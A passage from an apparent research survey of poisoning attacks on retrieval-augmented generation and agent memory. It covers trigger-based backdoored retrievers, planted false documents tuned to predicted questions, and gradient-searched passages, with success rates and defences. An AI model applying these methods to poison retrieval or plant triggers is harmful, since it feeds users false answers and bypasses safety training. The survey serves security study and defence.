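For the retrieval and refusal tests, the researchers inserted trigger words at random into existing questions, but for the bias tests they had ChatGPT write 300 queries on each topic, such as a request to analyse Trump's immigration policy. Only the ChatGPT queries resemble what people would ask of their own accord, so the 98.2% doesn't show how often natural questions would retrieve the planted passages. The bias results suggest that many would. GPT-4 was almost never negative about Trump without the attack, so planted passages must have reached it for roughly 72% of the Trump queries or more.

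### A retriever trained to recognise the trigger

In *TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024), the attacker controls the retriever as well as the corpus. The attacker trains a retriever to fetch certain planted texts whenever a query contains a trigger, then publishes the retriever and its database for others to download. The planted texts can be fluent rather than optimized gibberish, because the retriever has learned to link them to the trigger. The attacker needs no access to the generator, but the victim has to install the attacker's retriever, which is a far more demanding condition than getting a web page into someone's corpus.

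The paper describes three situations, and the trigger comes from different people in them:

- The attacker uses rare tokens as triggers, gets false answers from the system and spreads them as rumours. The attacker might also corrupt statistics that somebody else compiles with the system, for example from film reviews.
- Users write the trigger without knowing it, because the attacker has chosen a common phrase such as "Can you tell me".
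- Attackers or users send harmful requests, and the planted texts help them get past the generator's safety training.

By the stricter of the paper's two measures, rare tokens made Vicuna give the attacker's answer for 90.0% of queries on Natural Questions, and common phrases did so for 89.0%. On HotpotQA, the rates were 75.0% and 60.9%. Common phrases can therefore work nearly as well as rare tokens when the attacker has trained the retriever, at least for simple questions. Performance on ordinary queries stayed close to that of a clean system.

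A phrase like "Can you tell me" may introduce a question on any subject, however, so the attacker can't tell from it which false answer would be plausible. Cheng and colleagues handled this by linking each type of question to a fixed target. Questions asking "who" might all lead to the name Jordan, for example, a pattern users would probably notice fairly soon.

### Triggers for an agent's memory

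An agent is a language model that plans and carries out tasks with tools. Many agents keep a memory of past tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples for the next. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacked this memory. Each entry pairs an earlier request with its solution, and the retriever compares new requests with the earlier ones. A poisoned entry pairs a request containing the trigger with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop by a self-driving car. The attacker can add a few entries and has full access to the encoder.

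In Phantom the attacker fixes the word and searches for a document. AgentPoison fixes the poisoned action and searches for the trigger by minimizing

L_uni(τ) + λ L_cpt(τ)

L_uni is the negative of the average distance between requests with the trigger and the centres of the clusters that ordinary memory entries form. L_cpt is the average distance between requests with the trigger and their own mean. A good trigger therefore moves every request into the same small region, far from ordinary requests. Poisoned entries also contain the trigger, so they lie in that region and fill the retrieved results, since few ordinary entries are nearby. The search also requires the trigger to make the harmful action likely and to read fairly naturally in a sentence, as measured by a small language model.

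The attack needs only a few poisoned entries. The *AgentPoison* project page (2024) lists 20 for a driving agent, four for a question-answering agent and two for an agent that manages health records. Chen, Xiang and colleagues report average success rates of 82% for retrieval, which counts only tests where all the retrieved examples are poisoned, and 63% for the final harmful outcome. Performance on ordinary requests drops by less than 1%. The figure of over 80% in their abstract is therefore closer to the retrieval rate than to the rate of actual harm.

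Their threat model covers what the attacker can do to the memory and the encoder. It includes "injecting" the trigger into the query but doesn't specify who does this. Users are unlikely to type the trigger by chance, even if it reads naturally, because the search selects for phrases far from what they normally ask. The exact wording may matter less than it seems, since the researchers report on the project page that the attack still worked after they replaced the trigger with other words of the same meaning.

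In an agent, the trigger might also come from outside the user's request. The survey *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) describes agents with tampered models whose trigger can appear in an observation from the environment. The survey's cases do not involve poisoned memory, but if an agent used text from a web page to search a poisoned memory, someone who controlled the page could supply the trigger.

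### Who puts the trigger in the query

The authors of *MIRAGE* class AgentPoison, BadRAG and TrojanRAG as attacks that require query tampering. The original papers support this only in part.

| Attack | Trigger | Who should supply it | How it got into the test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Phantom* | a brand, name or other common word | users | real queries already contained it |
| *BadRAG* | any term from a topic | users | researchers inserted it at random, or had ChatGPT write about the topic |
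| *TrojanRAG*, rare tokens | meaningless letters | the attacker | researchers added it |
| *TrojanRAG*, common phrases | everyday wording | users | researchers added it |
| *AgentPoison* | an optimized phrase | the threat model names nobody | researchers added it |

The classification fits AgentPoison well, because someone has to put an unusual phrase into the request. It also fits BadRAG's question-answering experiments, in which the researchers altered the queries, but it conflicts with BadRAG's threat model, in which users mention the topic themselves. For TrojanRAG, the fit depends on the trigger and whose query contains it. Attackers don't change anyone else's query when they type rare tokens into their own, or when users write "Can you tell me" themselves. They would have to tamper with another person's query only if they wanted to use rare tokens against that person.

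A user asks how long the warranty on an Xbox console lasts, and the query's embedding is (0.28, 0.96). One attacker has planted a passage with the same embedding, targeting queries that contain "Xbox". Another has planted a passage targeting queries that contain a meaningless token. Its embedding is (0.28, −0.96), which is where this query's embedding would move if the token were added.

| Passage | Query as the user typed it | Query after someone adds the token |
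|---|---|---|
| Planted for "Xbox" | 1.00 | −0.84 |
| Planted for the token | −0.84 | 1.00 |
| Best genuine passage | 0.94 (B) | 0.00 (A) |

The passage for "Xbox" ranks first even though nobody has changed the query. The attacker only had to predict that someone would ask about an Xbox. The passage for the token ranks last unless someone changes the query after the user types it and before it reaches the retriever. An attacker who can make that change benefits from the artificial trigger, because genuine passages score poorly in such an unusual part of the embedding space. A natural trigger has to compete with real documents on the same subject, as passage B's score of 0.94 shows.

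A trigger attack therefore does not always require tampering with the query. The strongest evidence is Phantom's tests on real queries, and BadRAG's topic queries also support this. In terms of the four relations to a query, these attackers know one word of the query or its topic but cannot change its text.

An attacker who relies on prediction cannot choose which users to affect or when. The success rates also count only queries that contain the trigger, so the 93.3% for "nfl" does not measure how often users ask about the NFL. If one query in a thousand contained "nfl", the attack would affect fewer than one query in a thousand.

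The attacker also has to choose an effect that suits any question containing the trigger. This is probably why Phantom and BadRAG aim at refusals, hostile opinions and leaked documents. A passage that states a false warranty period would not help the attacker if a user asks which Xbox games support four players. An attacker who wants people to believe a particular false fact has to predict the question itself.

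## Poisoned documents written for a question known in advance

Zou and colleagues designed PoisonedRAG for an attacker who can predict a question that users will ask. The attacker chooses a target question, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and a target answer, such as "Tim Cook", and adds a few short texts to the corpus. The attack leaves the user's query unchanged and succeeds if the generator answers "Tim Cook" when someone later asks the question.

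### Two conditions for a planted text

Suppose the attacker has M target questions q_1 to q_M with target answers t_1 to t_M. The aim is to find a set Γ of planted texts that maximizes

(1/M) Σ 1[ F(q_i, R_k(q_i, D ∪ Γ)) = t_i ]

D ∪ Γ is the corpus with the planted texts added, R_k returns the top k documents from it, and F is the generator. The bracket equals 1 when the generator gives the target answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate. Maximizing it directly would require access to both the corpus and the generator, neither of which the PoisonedRAG attacker has.

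Zou and colleagues therefore replace the problem with two conditions for each planted text. The retrieval condition requires the text to be among the top k for the target question. The generation condition requires the generator to give the target answer when it reads only this text. In practice the generator will usually read other documents too, but a text that produces the target answer alone has a better chance of producing it alongside them.

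The two conditions can conflict. A bare copy of the question is easy to retrieve but contains no false answer. A well-written false statement might persuade the generator but rank too low to reach it. PoisonedRAG deals with this by joining two parts:

p = S ⊕ I

The passage I contains the false claim, and S gets the text retrieved. The attacker has a language model write I in about 30 words to support the target answer, then checks whether a model reading it gives that answer. If not, the attacker tries again. With GPT-4 as the writer, this took between one and three requests per text on average.

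The black-box and white-box versions differ only in S. A black-box attacker, who knows nothing about the retriever, sets S equal to the question, because no text resembles a question more closely than the question itself. A white-box attacker has the retriever's parameters and searches for

S = argmax sim(E(q), E(S′ ⊕ I)) over all candidate texts S′

The search starts from the question and uses HotFlip to improve it by replacing tokens, which took about 26 seconds per text. The black-box version doesn't need this search.

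In the three-passage example, the query is fixed at (1, 0), the genuine passage A scores 0.96, and k = 1. Suppose the false claim alone has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). It scores 0.80, so the retriever still returns A. Putting the question before the claim might move the embedding to about (0.98, 0.20), which scores 0.98 and displaces A. A white-box search could continue until the planted passage reaches (1, 0) and scores 1.00. With k = 2, however, the generator would also receive A, so its input would contain two conflicting answers. Planting several texts for the same question can prevent this by pushing A out of the top k.

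### How often PoisonedRAG worked

The main experiments used 100 factual questions from each of three datasets, and GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers. The retriever, Contriever, returned five texts per question (k = 5), and the attacker planted five texts for each question, enough to fill every place. The table gives the success rates for PaLM 2, a Google model, and the range over all eight generators tested.

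| Dataset | Clean texts | Black-box, PaLM 2 | Black-box, all models | White-box, PaLM 2 | White-box, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 88–97% | 97% | 94–99% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 93–99% | 94% | 91–99% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 89–96% | 90% | 74–93% |

The attack works even in a very large corpus because a planted text competes only with the passages nearest to the question. When Zou and colleagues used a Wikipedia corpus of 21 million chunks, the black-box version still succeeded on 94% to 100% of the questions.

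Access to the retriever brought little benefit. On Natural Questions, the white-box texts made up all of the retrieved texts and the black-box texts made up 96%, but with PaLM 2 both versions changed 97% of the answers. On HotpotQA, the white-box version did worse. Zou and colleagues suspect that HotFlip's replacements slightly garble the text, and that a copy of the question also makes the generator more likely to give the attacker's answer.

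The researchers also planted the false claim without S, the retrieval part. The attack's success rate fell to 69% on Natural Questions and 57% on MS MARCO, because the retriever found only about half or a third of the planted texts, but it was 100% on HotpotQA. S is therefore not always necessary, and how much it helps depends on how closely the genuine passages match the question.

More complicated systems were harder to mislead. Self-RAG and CRAG, two designs that check whether retrieved documents are relevant or useful, gave the attacker's answer to 73–87% of questions under the black-box attack. An agent that searches in several steps did so for 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO. The agent writes its own search queries, so part of the drop may come from queries that no longer match the question planted in the documents.

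Zou and colleagues then tried to filter out the planted texts by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. Gibberish has high perplexity, but the black-box texts consist of an ordinary question and a passage written by GPT-4. A threshold that caught most of them also caught a large share of the clean texts. The white-box texts were only slightly easier to detect. The test is hard to interpret because they name cl100k_base as the model used to calculate perplexity, but cl100k_base is a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and assigns no probabilities.

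Removing exact duplicates had no effect either. Five texts planted for one question may begin with the same words, but the false passages that follow differ, so a filter that compares whole texts does not remove them.

### One text per question

An attacker who plants five texts can easily outnumber the genuine evidence. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to judge the relevance of the top five passages for 50 questions from Natural Questions. For most questions, fewer than three of the five were relevant. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants one text per question, so up to four genuine passages can reach the generator alongside it.

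CorruptRAG, like the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, includes a copy of the question in the poisoned document so that it will be retrieved. The rest of the text presents the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as the latest. This is meant to make the generator disregard genuine passages that contradict the attacker's answer. In one version the attacker fills in a fixed template, and in the other a language model rewrites the filled-in template as a more natural passage.

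With one planted text and five retrieved texts (k = 5), CorruptRAG's template version succeeded on 89% to 97% of Natural Questions queries, depending on the generator, and its rewritten version on 85% to 95%. PoisonedRAG's black-box version, also limited to one planted text, succeeded on 52% to 69%. The retriever found nearly all of the planted texts in each case, so the difference came from the generation step. CorruptRAG's success rate stayed similar when Zhang and colleagues raised k from 5 to 30.

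The attacker has to know the correct answer to call it outdated, but for most factual questions the answer is easy to find. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the RAG system itself. Their threat model also has the attacker submit the target queries, but the attack misleads other people only if they ask the question too.

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) take the idea of discrediting the correct answer further. Their attacker plants the question followed by a passage of at most 100 words that names the correct answer and gives an invented reason why other sources got it wrong. Naming the correct answer helped the attack in their tests, although it might have been expected to remind the generator of what it learned in training. Across four models, average success on Natural Questions was 79.0% with the full passage, 70.8% when the passage rejected the correct answer without naming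 it, and 58.5% when it only asserted the false one.

They compared DenialRAG with four other ways of writing a single planted text. One was AuthChain, which supports the false answer with invented expert citations, and another was a direct instruction to give that answer. The table shows success rates on Natural Questions for six of their eight models, and its CorruptRAG results are for the rewritten version of that attack.

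| Generator | DenialRAG | CorruptRAG | PoisonedRAG | Direct instruction | AuthChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 77% | 68% | 50% | 87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 79% | 49% | 86% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 44% | 33% | 41% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 82% | 55% | 92% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 76% | 46% | 54% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 60% | 60% | 49% | 34% | 48% |

The most effective attack depends on the generator, so an attacker who doesn't know which generator a system uses can't tell which kind of text to plant. Newer models are not consistently safer. GPT-5.2 followed a planted instruction on 92% of questions, more than twice as often as the older GPT-4o.

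CorruptRAG also did much worse here than in its own paper. Its success rate was 44% instead of 85% with GPT-4o, and 79% instead of 95% with GPT-4o-mini. One likely reason is that Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. Zhang and colleagues drew their questions at random, so they probably included some that the system would have got wrong anyway, which are presumably easier to corrupt.

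The success rates in the table may still be too high. They include any response that contains the attacker's answer, even if the generator also reports the correct answer and prefers it. CorruptRAG and DenialRAG place two answers side by side, which makes such responses more likely than with PoisonedRAG.

### Splitting up the false claim

All of these attacks put the false answer and its link to the question into one document, where a filter can look for it. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the claim between two documents. In the paper's example, the attacker wants the system to name Argentina as the winner of the 2018 World Cup. One planted document states that Argentina won a different tournament, and the other states that the same country won both that tournament and the 2018 World Cup. Neither document gives the false answer, but a generator that reads both can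 infer it.

The attack planted two documents per question, and the retriever returned ten passages (k = 10), so genuine passages could outnumber planted ones by four to one. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the generator, the attack succeeded on 88.0% of questions from Natural Questions, 90.3% from HotpotQA and 83.3% from MS MARCO. PoisonedRAG with two texts succeeded on 32.3%, 76.2% and 51.3%, respectively.

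Most of this advantage came from the phrase the attacker adds to the end of each document, rather than from splitting the claim. The phrase makes the document look authoritative or encourages the generator to connect the two documents. The attacker first chooses phrases that work on a sample of questions, then adapts them to each target question with up to 25 queries to the victim's system. The table shows how much each step contributed with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

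| Version | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split claim only | 42.0% | 66.0% | 40.0% |
| With phrases chosen on sample questions | 50.0% | 65.0% | 22.0% |
| With phrases adapted to each question | 88.0% | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The phrases chosen in advance made little difference on two datasets and did harm on the third. The large gain came from trying variants on the target question until one worked. To test a variant, the attacker sends the victim's system the question together with the two planted documents, and the system retrieves more context from the clean corpus. The attacker needs to query the system, which PoisonedRAG doesn't require, but doesn't need to edit the corpus repeatedly.

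InceptionRAG was harder to filter than the older attacks, though the advantage varied. Against a filter that looks for unusual attention patterns, it succeeded 72.3% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 16.7% for PoisonedRAG. Another filter reduced its success rate to 15.3% on HotpotQA. Zhang and colleagues also propose a defence in which the generator answers from each document separately and the system takes a majority vote. This lowered the attack's success because the generator never read the two halves together, but it also made the system noticeably worse at genuine questions that require facts from several documents.

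Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, spread a false claim across five documents. Each is a neutral paragraph on the subject, with about a fifth of its words devoted to the claim. One document might blur the difference between the right and wrong answers, while another treats the wrong answer as background knowledge. None mentions the correct answer. Each contains key terms from the question rather than the full question.

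They tested the attack in 108 configurations, varying the dataset, retriever, generator, number of retrieved documents (k), number of databases, and number of poisoned databases. They used a regression to estimate how much each factor changed the success rate with the others held fixed. Raising k from 2 to 5 added about 8 percentage points, as expected, since the attack needs several of its documents in the same context. Adding a clean second database lowered success by about 8 points, but poisoning that database too added 11.

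Pereira and colleagues found these documents less conspicuous than those of a direct poisoning attack, using a measure they designed themselves. The measure gives the most points to sentences that state the false answer, and the attack keeps such sentences to a minimum. The result therefore confirms that the documents follow the attack's design, but it is weaker evidence that a filter based on other signs would miss them.

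### Small changes to existing documents

An attacker can also start from an existing document. GARAG, an earlier attack, makes low-level changes to documents, such as typing errors, which can change the system's final answer. *The Silent Saboteur* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ReGENT, an attack designed to make changes that people won't notice. It takes a document that ranks just too low to reach the generator, replaces about 3% to 5% of its words and adds the altered copy to the corpus alongside the original.

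ReGENT first trains a substitute retriever to imitate the victim's, using the documents that the victim's system retrieves for each query. It then uses reinforcement learning to choose which words in a document to replace. It rewards replacements that bring the document closer to the query and make the generator rely on it more, and penalizes those that change the meaning too much. In tests on 100 factual questions from MS MARCO, the altered document was among the three documents retrieved for 64% to 66% of them and led to a wrong answer for 40% to 45%, depending on the generator.

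These rates are lower than those of the attacks above, even though the goal is easier because any wrong answer caused by the document counts. However, human judges rated the altered documents 4.49 out of 5 for naturalness, while documents containing planted instructions scored below 1.7. The attack also presumably needs a suitable existing document, because a few synonyms can improve a document's rank but can hardly introduce a new false claim.

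### Blocking an answer or shifting an opinion

In a jamming attack, as Pereira and colleagues describe it, the attacker plants a blocker document that makes the system decline or fail to answer a target question. The refusal attacks in Phantom and BadRAG have the same aim, but their documents are written for a trigger instead of one question.

Other attackers want to change the system's position on a disputed subject. Song and colleagues tested ReGENT on 100 controversial topics from an encyclopedia, using a corpus of about 2,000 documents, and reversed the system's stance on 41% to 47% of them. With Llama 3 as the generator, the altered document was retrieved more often than for factual questions (79% against 65%), but once retrieved, it changed the answer less often (59% against 69%). The researchers attribute this to the range of views on such topics, which gives the attacker more documents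 to choose from and the generator more to compare.

Planted instructions changed the stance far more often, on 98% of topics. But giving the generator a defensive prompt sharply reduced their success, while reducing ReGENT's only slightly.

### When users word the question differently

Every attack in this section uses the target question to get its documents retrieved. PoisonedRAG's black-box version, CorruptRAG and DenialRAG copy the question into the planted text. InceptionRAG puts the question at the top of each document and its main words at the bottom, Pereira and colleagues include the question's key terms, and ReGENT chooses replacement words using the query. The main tests use the question the attacker prepared for, but real users may ask for the same fact in other words.

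In the three-passage example, the attacker has planted a text at (1, 0). A user rewords the question, which moves its embedding by about 16 degrees to (0.96, 0.28). Passage A scores 1.00 and the planted text scores 0.96, so with k = 1 the attack fails. With k = 2 the retriever still returns the planted text, along with A. A small change in wording can therefore determine whether the planted text is retrieved when k = 1 and the scores are close, but it may matter much less when k is larger.

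An operator could defend against planted texts by having a language model paraphrase every question before retrieval, so that the question no longer matches the copy of it in a planted text. Zou and colleagues tested this defence by having GPT-4 write five paraphrases of each target question while leaving the planted texts unchanged. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested it on attacks that use one planted text. The table compares attack success before and after paraphrasing, with PaLM 2 as the generator in the first row and GPT-4o-mini in the others.

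| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, five texts | 97% → 87% | 99% → 93% | 91% → 79% |
| PoisonedRAG, one text | 49% → 48% | 65% → 64% | 40% → 35% |
| CorruptRAG, one text | 79% → 81% | 87% → 87% | 74% → 70% |
| DenialRAG, one text | 84% → 76% | 87% → 88% | 84% → 65% |

Rewording helps in some cases and makes almost no difference in others. Zhurekbay and colleagues call the effect limited, citing HotpotQA, where it is smallest. Across the six models they tested with this defence, DenialRAG's success rate fell by 8 to 16 percentage points on Natural Questions and 10 to 19 on MS MARCO. Zhang and colleagues also found a larger drop on MS MARCO in their CorruptRAG tests, where success fell from above 90% to 74% and 79% for the two versions of the attack.

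Part of the loss comes from retrieval. With PoisonedRAG's five black-box texts on MS MARCO, paraphrasing reduced the planted share of retrieved texts from 89% to 70%. On HotpotQA, every retrieved text was still a planted one after paraphrasing, yet the attack's success rate dropped by six points. The changed wording must have affected the generator there, perhaps because the planted text no longer repeated the question.

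Zhang and colleagues argue in the InceptionRAG paper that an attacker who plants documents in advance can't rely on the user's exact wording. They prepared documents for the original questions and searched with five rewritten versions of each. The retriever returned both documents 99.9% of the time. The test measured only retrieval, so it doesn't show whether the carefully adapted phrases still influence the generator's answer. For MS MARCO the rate was 99.8%, but a separate test of the same retriever, apparently with the original questions, gave 95.0%. Rewording should not make retrieval easier, so the two tests probably differed in some other way.

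GPT-4's paraphrases are a fairly mild test because they ask for the same fact in complete, correctly spelled sentences. In the tests by Perçin and colleagues, misspellings hurt retrieval far more than formal rewording did. Misspellings might also make planted texts harder to retrieve, although they have the same effect on the genuine passages that compete with them. An attacker could plant a text for each likely wording, but would then lose the advantage of needing only one.

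A question on the same subject can also ask for a different fact. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a CorruptRAG text that gives the current century as the 19th. The text works when a user asks what century it is, but a user who asks whether we are living in the 19th century still gets the correct answer. They designed the rewritten version of CorruptRAG partly to influence such related questions. Paraphrasing tests don't cover such questions, because every paraphrase has the same target answer.

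As with the trigger attacks, the success rates also don't account for how rarely users ask the question the attacker predicted. Suppose two queries in a thousand asked the target question, one in the exact words and one reworded. At PoisonedRAG's success rates for MS MARCO, 91% for the exact wording and 79% for the reworded question, the attack would produce about 1.7 wrong answers per thousand queries. The success rate on a benchmark that submits only the exact question would still be 91%. To affect the other 998 queries, the attacker would need documents that do not depend on a predicted question.

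## Poisoned documents written for questions the attacker has not seen

In the study by Zhong and colleagues, the attacker has not seen the queries that users will send, but has a large sample of earlier ones. The attacker tries to plant a few passages that will appear in the results for as many future queries as possible. A single passage cannot have an embedding close to that of every query, so the attacker groups the sample queries by the similarity of their embeddings and makes one passage for each group.

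### One passage for each group of queries

For a group of queries Q, the attacker looks for the passage a that maximizes

(1/|Q|) Σ E_q(q) · E_p(a)

where E_q and E_p are the retriever's encoders for queries and passages, and the sum runs over the queries in the group. HotFlip supplies the replacements, and each finished passage is 50 tokens long. The passage for a group of basketball questions was gibberish, but it included words associated with a famous team and a famous player.

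Zhong and colleagues used the 132,803 training queries of Natural Questions to make passages, then tested them on 3,452 other queries. With Contriever, a single passage reached the top 20 for 84.2% of the test queries. With ten passages, at least one did so for 98.1%. DPR and ANCE were much harder to attack, but on every retriever, 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, reached at least half of the test queries.

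The Contriever passages also worked on subjects the attacker had no sample questions from. The researchers added 50 passages made from Natural Questions to other collections. At least one reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions about finance and 76.1% of queries in a collection of scientific papers. The researchers then repeated the test with only one passage per query, the one made for the group of Natural Questions queries most similar to it. Success on the scientific papers fell to 28.6%, so most of the earlier successes had come from passages made for less similar queries.

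A passage can do this because Contriever ranks by dot product, which favors long vectors. Suppose two unrelated queries have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the corpus holds passages A, B and C from the earlier example. The attacker plants a passage at (1.5, 1.5), whose direction is halfway between those of the queries.

| Query | Best genuine passage | Planted passage, dot product | Planted passage, cosine |
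|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.96 (A) | 1.50 | 0.71 |
| (0, 1) | 0.80 (B and C) | 1.50 | 0.71 |

The planted passage wins both times by dot product and loses both times by cosine. Zhong and colleagues found the same effect when they capped the length of Contriever's passage vectors. A cap of 1.75 cut the success rate of 50 planted passages from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the retriever's accuracy on ordinary queries fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%. The study's most striking results therefore depend on a weakness of one retriever that an operator can largely remove.

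The attack failed against BM25, a keyword search method. The passages designed for BM25 consisted of the same common word repeated 50 times, and none of them reached the top 20 results for any query.

### Why these passages rarely change the answer

The formula above includes neither a false claim nor the generator, so the search doesn't optimize for text that would lead a generator to a false answer, or even for text that makes sense. This explains why the method changed so few answers in the PoisonedRAG experiments. The gibberish is also easy to detect. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, separated the planted passages from genuine ones almost perfectly based on how improbable their wording was.

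To add a message, Zhong and colleagues started each passage with a fixed sentence stating a conspiracy theory and optimized only the remaining tokens. With Contriever, the attack's success rate fell from 84.2% to 11.7% for one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% for ten. They conclude that a user would see the message after two or three queries. An attacker can show many people the same message this way without knowing their questions, but can't write false answers to those questions. For example, a user who asks who played guitar on a song wouldn't find the answer in a conspiracy theory.

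### Faster searches that still need the retriever

In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) found that the original search code took about four hours on one graphics processor to make a single passage. They cut this to 15 minutes by comparing the passage with the average embedding of a batch of queries instead of with each query separately.

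For a retriever that uses the dot product, this shortcut doesn't change the average score. Take two queries at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Passage B, at (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.60 with the first and 1.00 with the second, an average of 0.80. The average of the two queries is (0.8, 0.4), and B's dot product with it is 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.80.

The table compares the results on Natural Questions that Zhong and colleagues published with those that Li and colleagues got from the original code and from their faster version. Each figure is the share of test queries for which a planted passage was among the top 20 passages retrieved.

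| Retriever | 1 passage, published | 1 passage, original code | 50 passages, published | 50 passages, original code | 50 passages, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 48.4% | 80.9% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 1.0% | 34.3% | 34.5% | 43.4% |
| DPR trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.3% | 24.4% | 31.5% |
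| DPR trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 7.0% | 12.0% |

Most of the reproduced results agree fairly well with the published ones. The exception is the fine-tuned Contriever, where one passage succeeded on 48.4% of queries instead of the published 0.5%. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error in the original paper and asked about it, but had received no reply. The published figures for 50 passages on this retriever are also lower than the reproduced ones, especially on MS MARCO (34.9% against 95.3%), so a single misprint would not explain the whole discrepancy.

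Li and colleagues confirmed in their reproduction that the passages seldom work on a retriever other than the one used in the search. They tested passages from each of seven retrievers on the other six, and most success rates were 0.0%. An attacker who doesn't know which retriever a system uses would therefore gain little from the faster search.

They also report that the attack is weaker against more advanced retrievers. Dragon+, the most recent one they tested, was still vulnerable when the attacker had its parameters, but less so than Contriever. Vector length may be part of the reason. In one test, the vectors of planted passages for Contriever had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for genuine passages, while for Dragon+ the averages were 70.87 and 65.65. However, DPR is older than Contriever and was much harder to attack, so newer retrievers are not reliably safer.

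Other researchers have improved the search. According to Li and colleagues, a 2024 method called approximate greedy gradient descent (AGGD) selects candidate tokens differently but otherwise follows the same procedure. Like GASLITE, it uses the retriever's gradients, so the attacker needs the retriever's parameters or a close copy. GASLITE also needed sample queries, and even with them it reached only a small share of queries when the queries could be on any subject.

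Li and colleagues did not use sample queries. They grouped the passages of the corpus and made each planted passage similar to the average of a group. They tested this on two small collections, one of arguments and one of financial questions, planting passages equal to 0.01% of each corpus, or about one passage in the first and six in the second. With both versions of Contriever, at least one planted passage reached the top 20 for more than 80% of queries. The attack had minimal effect on DPR and Dragon+.

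This attacker needs the corpus but no queries. Li and colleagues describe a setting in which the attacker knows only part of the corpus, but they formed the groups from all of it. In the collection of arguments, the test queries are also full arguments. They average 193 words, about as long as the documents, which makes the documents unusually good substitutes for queries. But the attack also worked on the financial questions, which average only 11 words.

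### How MIRAGE simulates the people who ask

MIRAGE, the attack of Chen and colleagues, tries to choose the answer without having the user's question, a sample of queries or access to the victim's system. The attacker can add one document to the corpus. They start from a genuine source document, such as a news article or a medical guideline, and pick a fact f in it to replace with a false version f′. The aim is to find the document d that maximizes

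E_{q ~ Q(f)} [ I_ret(q, d) × I_gen(q, f′, d) ]

Q(f) stands for all the ways users might ask about f. I_ret is 1 if d is among the top k documents for the query q, and I_gen is 1 if the answer supports f′. Their product is 1 only if both happen, and E averages it over the possible queries. The attacker can't observe Q(f), so MIRAGE uses a language model to generate queries that represent it.

The model writes questions about the fact as six kinds of user, based on a 1987 study of how people look for information. For example, a novice asks for basic definitions, an analyst wants exact figures, and a critic looks for weaknesses in a claim. The model writes three questions for each kind of user, 18 in total. It also rewrites the source document to support the false version of the fact, keeping the original style and structure.

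MIRAGE then works one question from each simulated user into the false document. It turns the questions into ordinary sentences and transitions rather than copying them as PoisonedRAG does. This rewording should bring the document closer to real queries on the subject. The questions were written from the genuine document and could reintroduce the truth, so the model has to keep the false version wherever the two conflict.

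The last stage improves the document by trial and error on substitute models that the attacker runs. A substitute retriever measures how similar the document is to a sample of the invented questions. A substitute generator reads the genuine and false documents together and answers one of the questions, and a third model judges whether the false document misled it. The two results, each on a scale from 0 to 100, count equally:

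S(d) = 0.5 S_ret(d) + 0.5 S_mis(d)

A version that scores 80 for retrieval and 50 for misleading the generator gets 65. A version that scores 70 and 90 gets 80, so MIRAGE ranks it higher even though it is slightly harder to retrieve. In each round, a language model compares the best and worst versions, explains the difference, and uses the explanation to write six new versions. The process runs for at most 20 rounds and needs no gradients.

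MIRAGE can also target a whole document instead of one fact. It then falsifies many of the document's claims and generates questions about each one, to mislead people who ask about any of those claims.

### How well MIRAGE worked

Chen and colleagues tested MIRAGE on biomedical literature (BioASQ), financial reports (FinQA) and news about events in the United States (TiEBe). The documents are much longer than those in Natural Questions, so a false claim has to compete with more surrounding text. But the corpora are far smaller, with about 40,000 documents in BioASQ and between 2,000 and 3,200 in the others. They ran 1,000 tests on each dataset, adding one false document for each test and removing it afterwards. The attack used only invented questions to write the document, and the test used the dataset's own question.

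The victim's system used Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the retriever and GPT-4o mini as the generator, with k = 5. Both models were different from the substitutes. Another language model judged whether each answer contained the error that the false document was written to cause. In a check on TiEBe, its verdicts agreed closely with human ones.

The published success rates apparently count only tests in which the retriever returned the false document, because the success rate on BioASQ is higher than the retrieval rate, and the paper leaves the success rate undefined for attacks whose documents were never retrieved. Multiplying the success rate by the retrieval rate gives the share of all tests in which the attack changed the answer. The table shows this overall share for MIRAGE and for PoisonedRAG, the strongest of the six other attacks in the single-fact tests.

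| Target | Dataset | MIRAGE: retrieved | MIRAGE: changed the answer once retrieved | MIRAGE: overall | PoisonedRAG: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | BioASQ | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% | 39.2% |
| One fact | FinQA | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% | 83.3% |
| One fact | TiEBe | 100% | 74.8% | 74.8% | 54.3% |
| Whole document | BioASQ | 40.2% | 46.8% | 18.8% | 8.5% |
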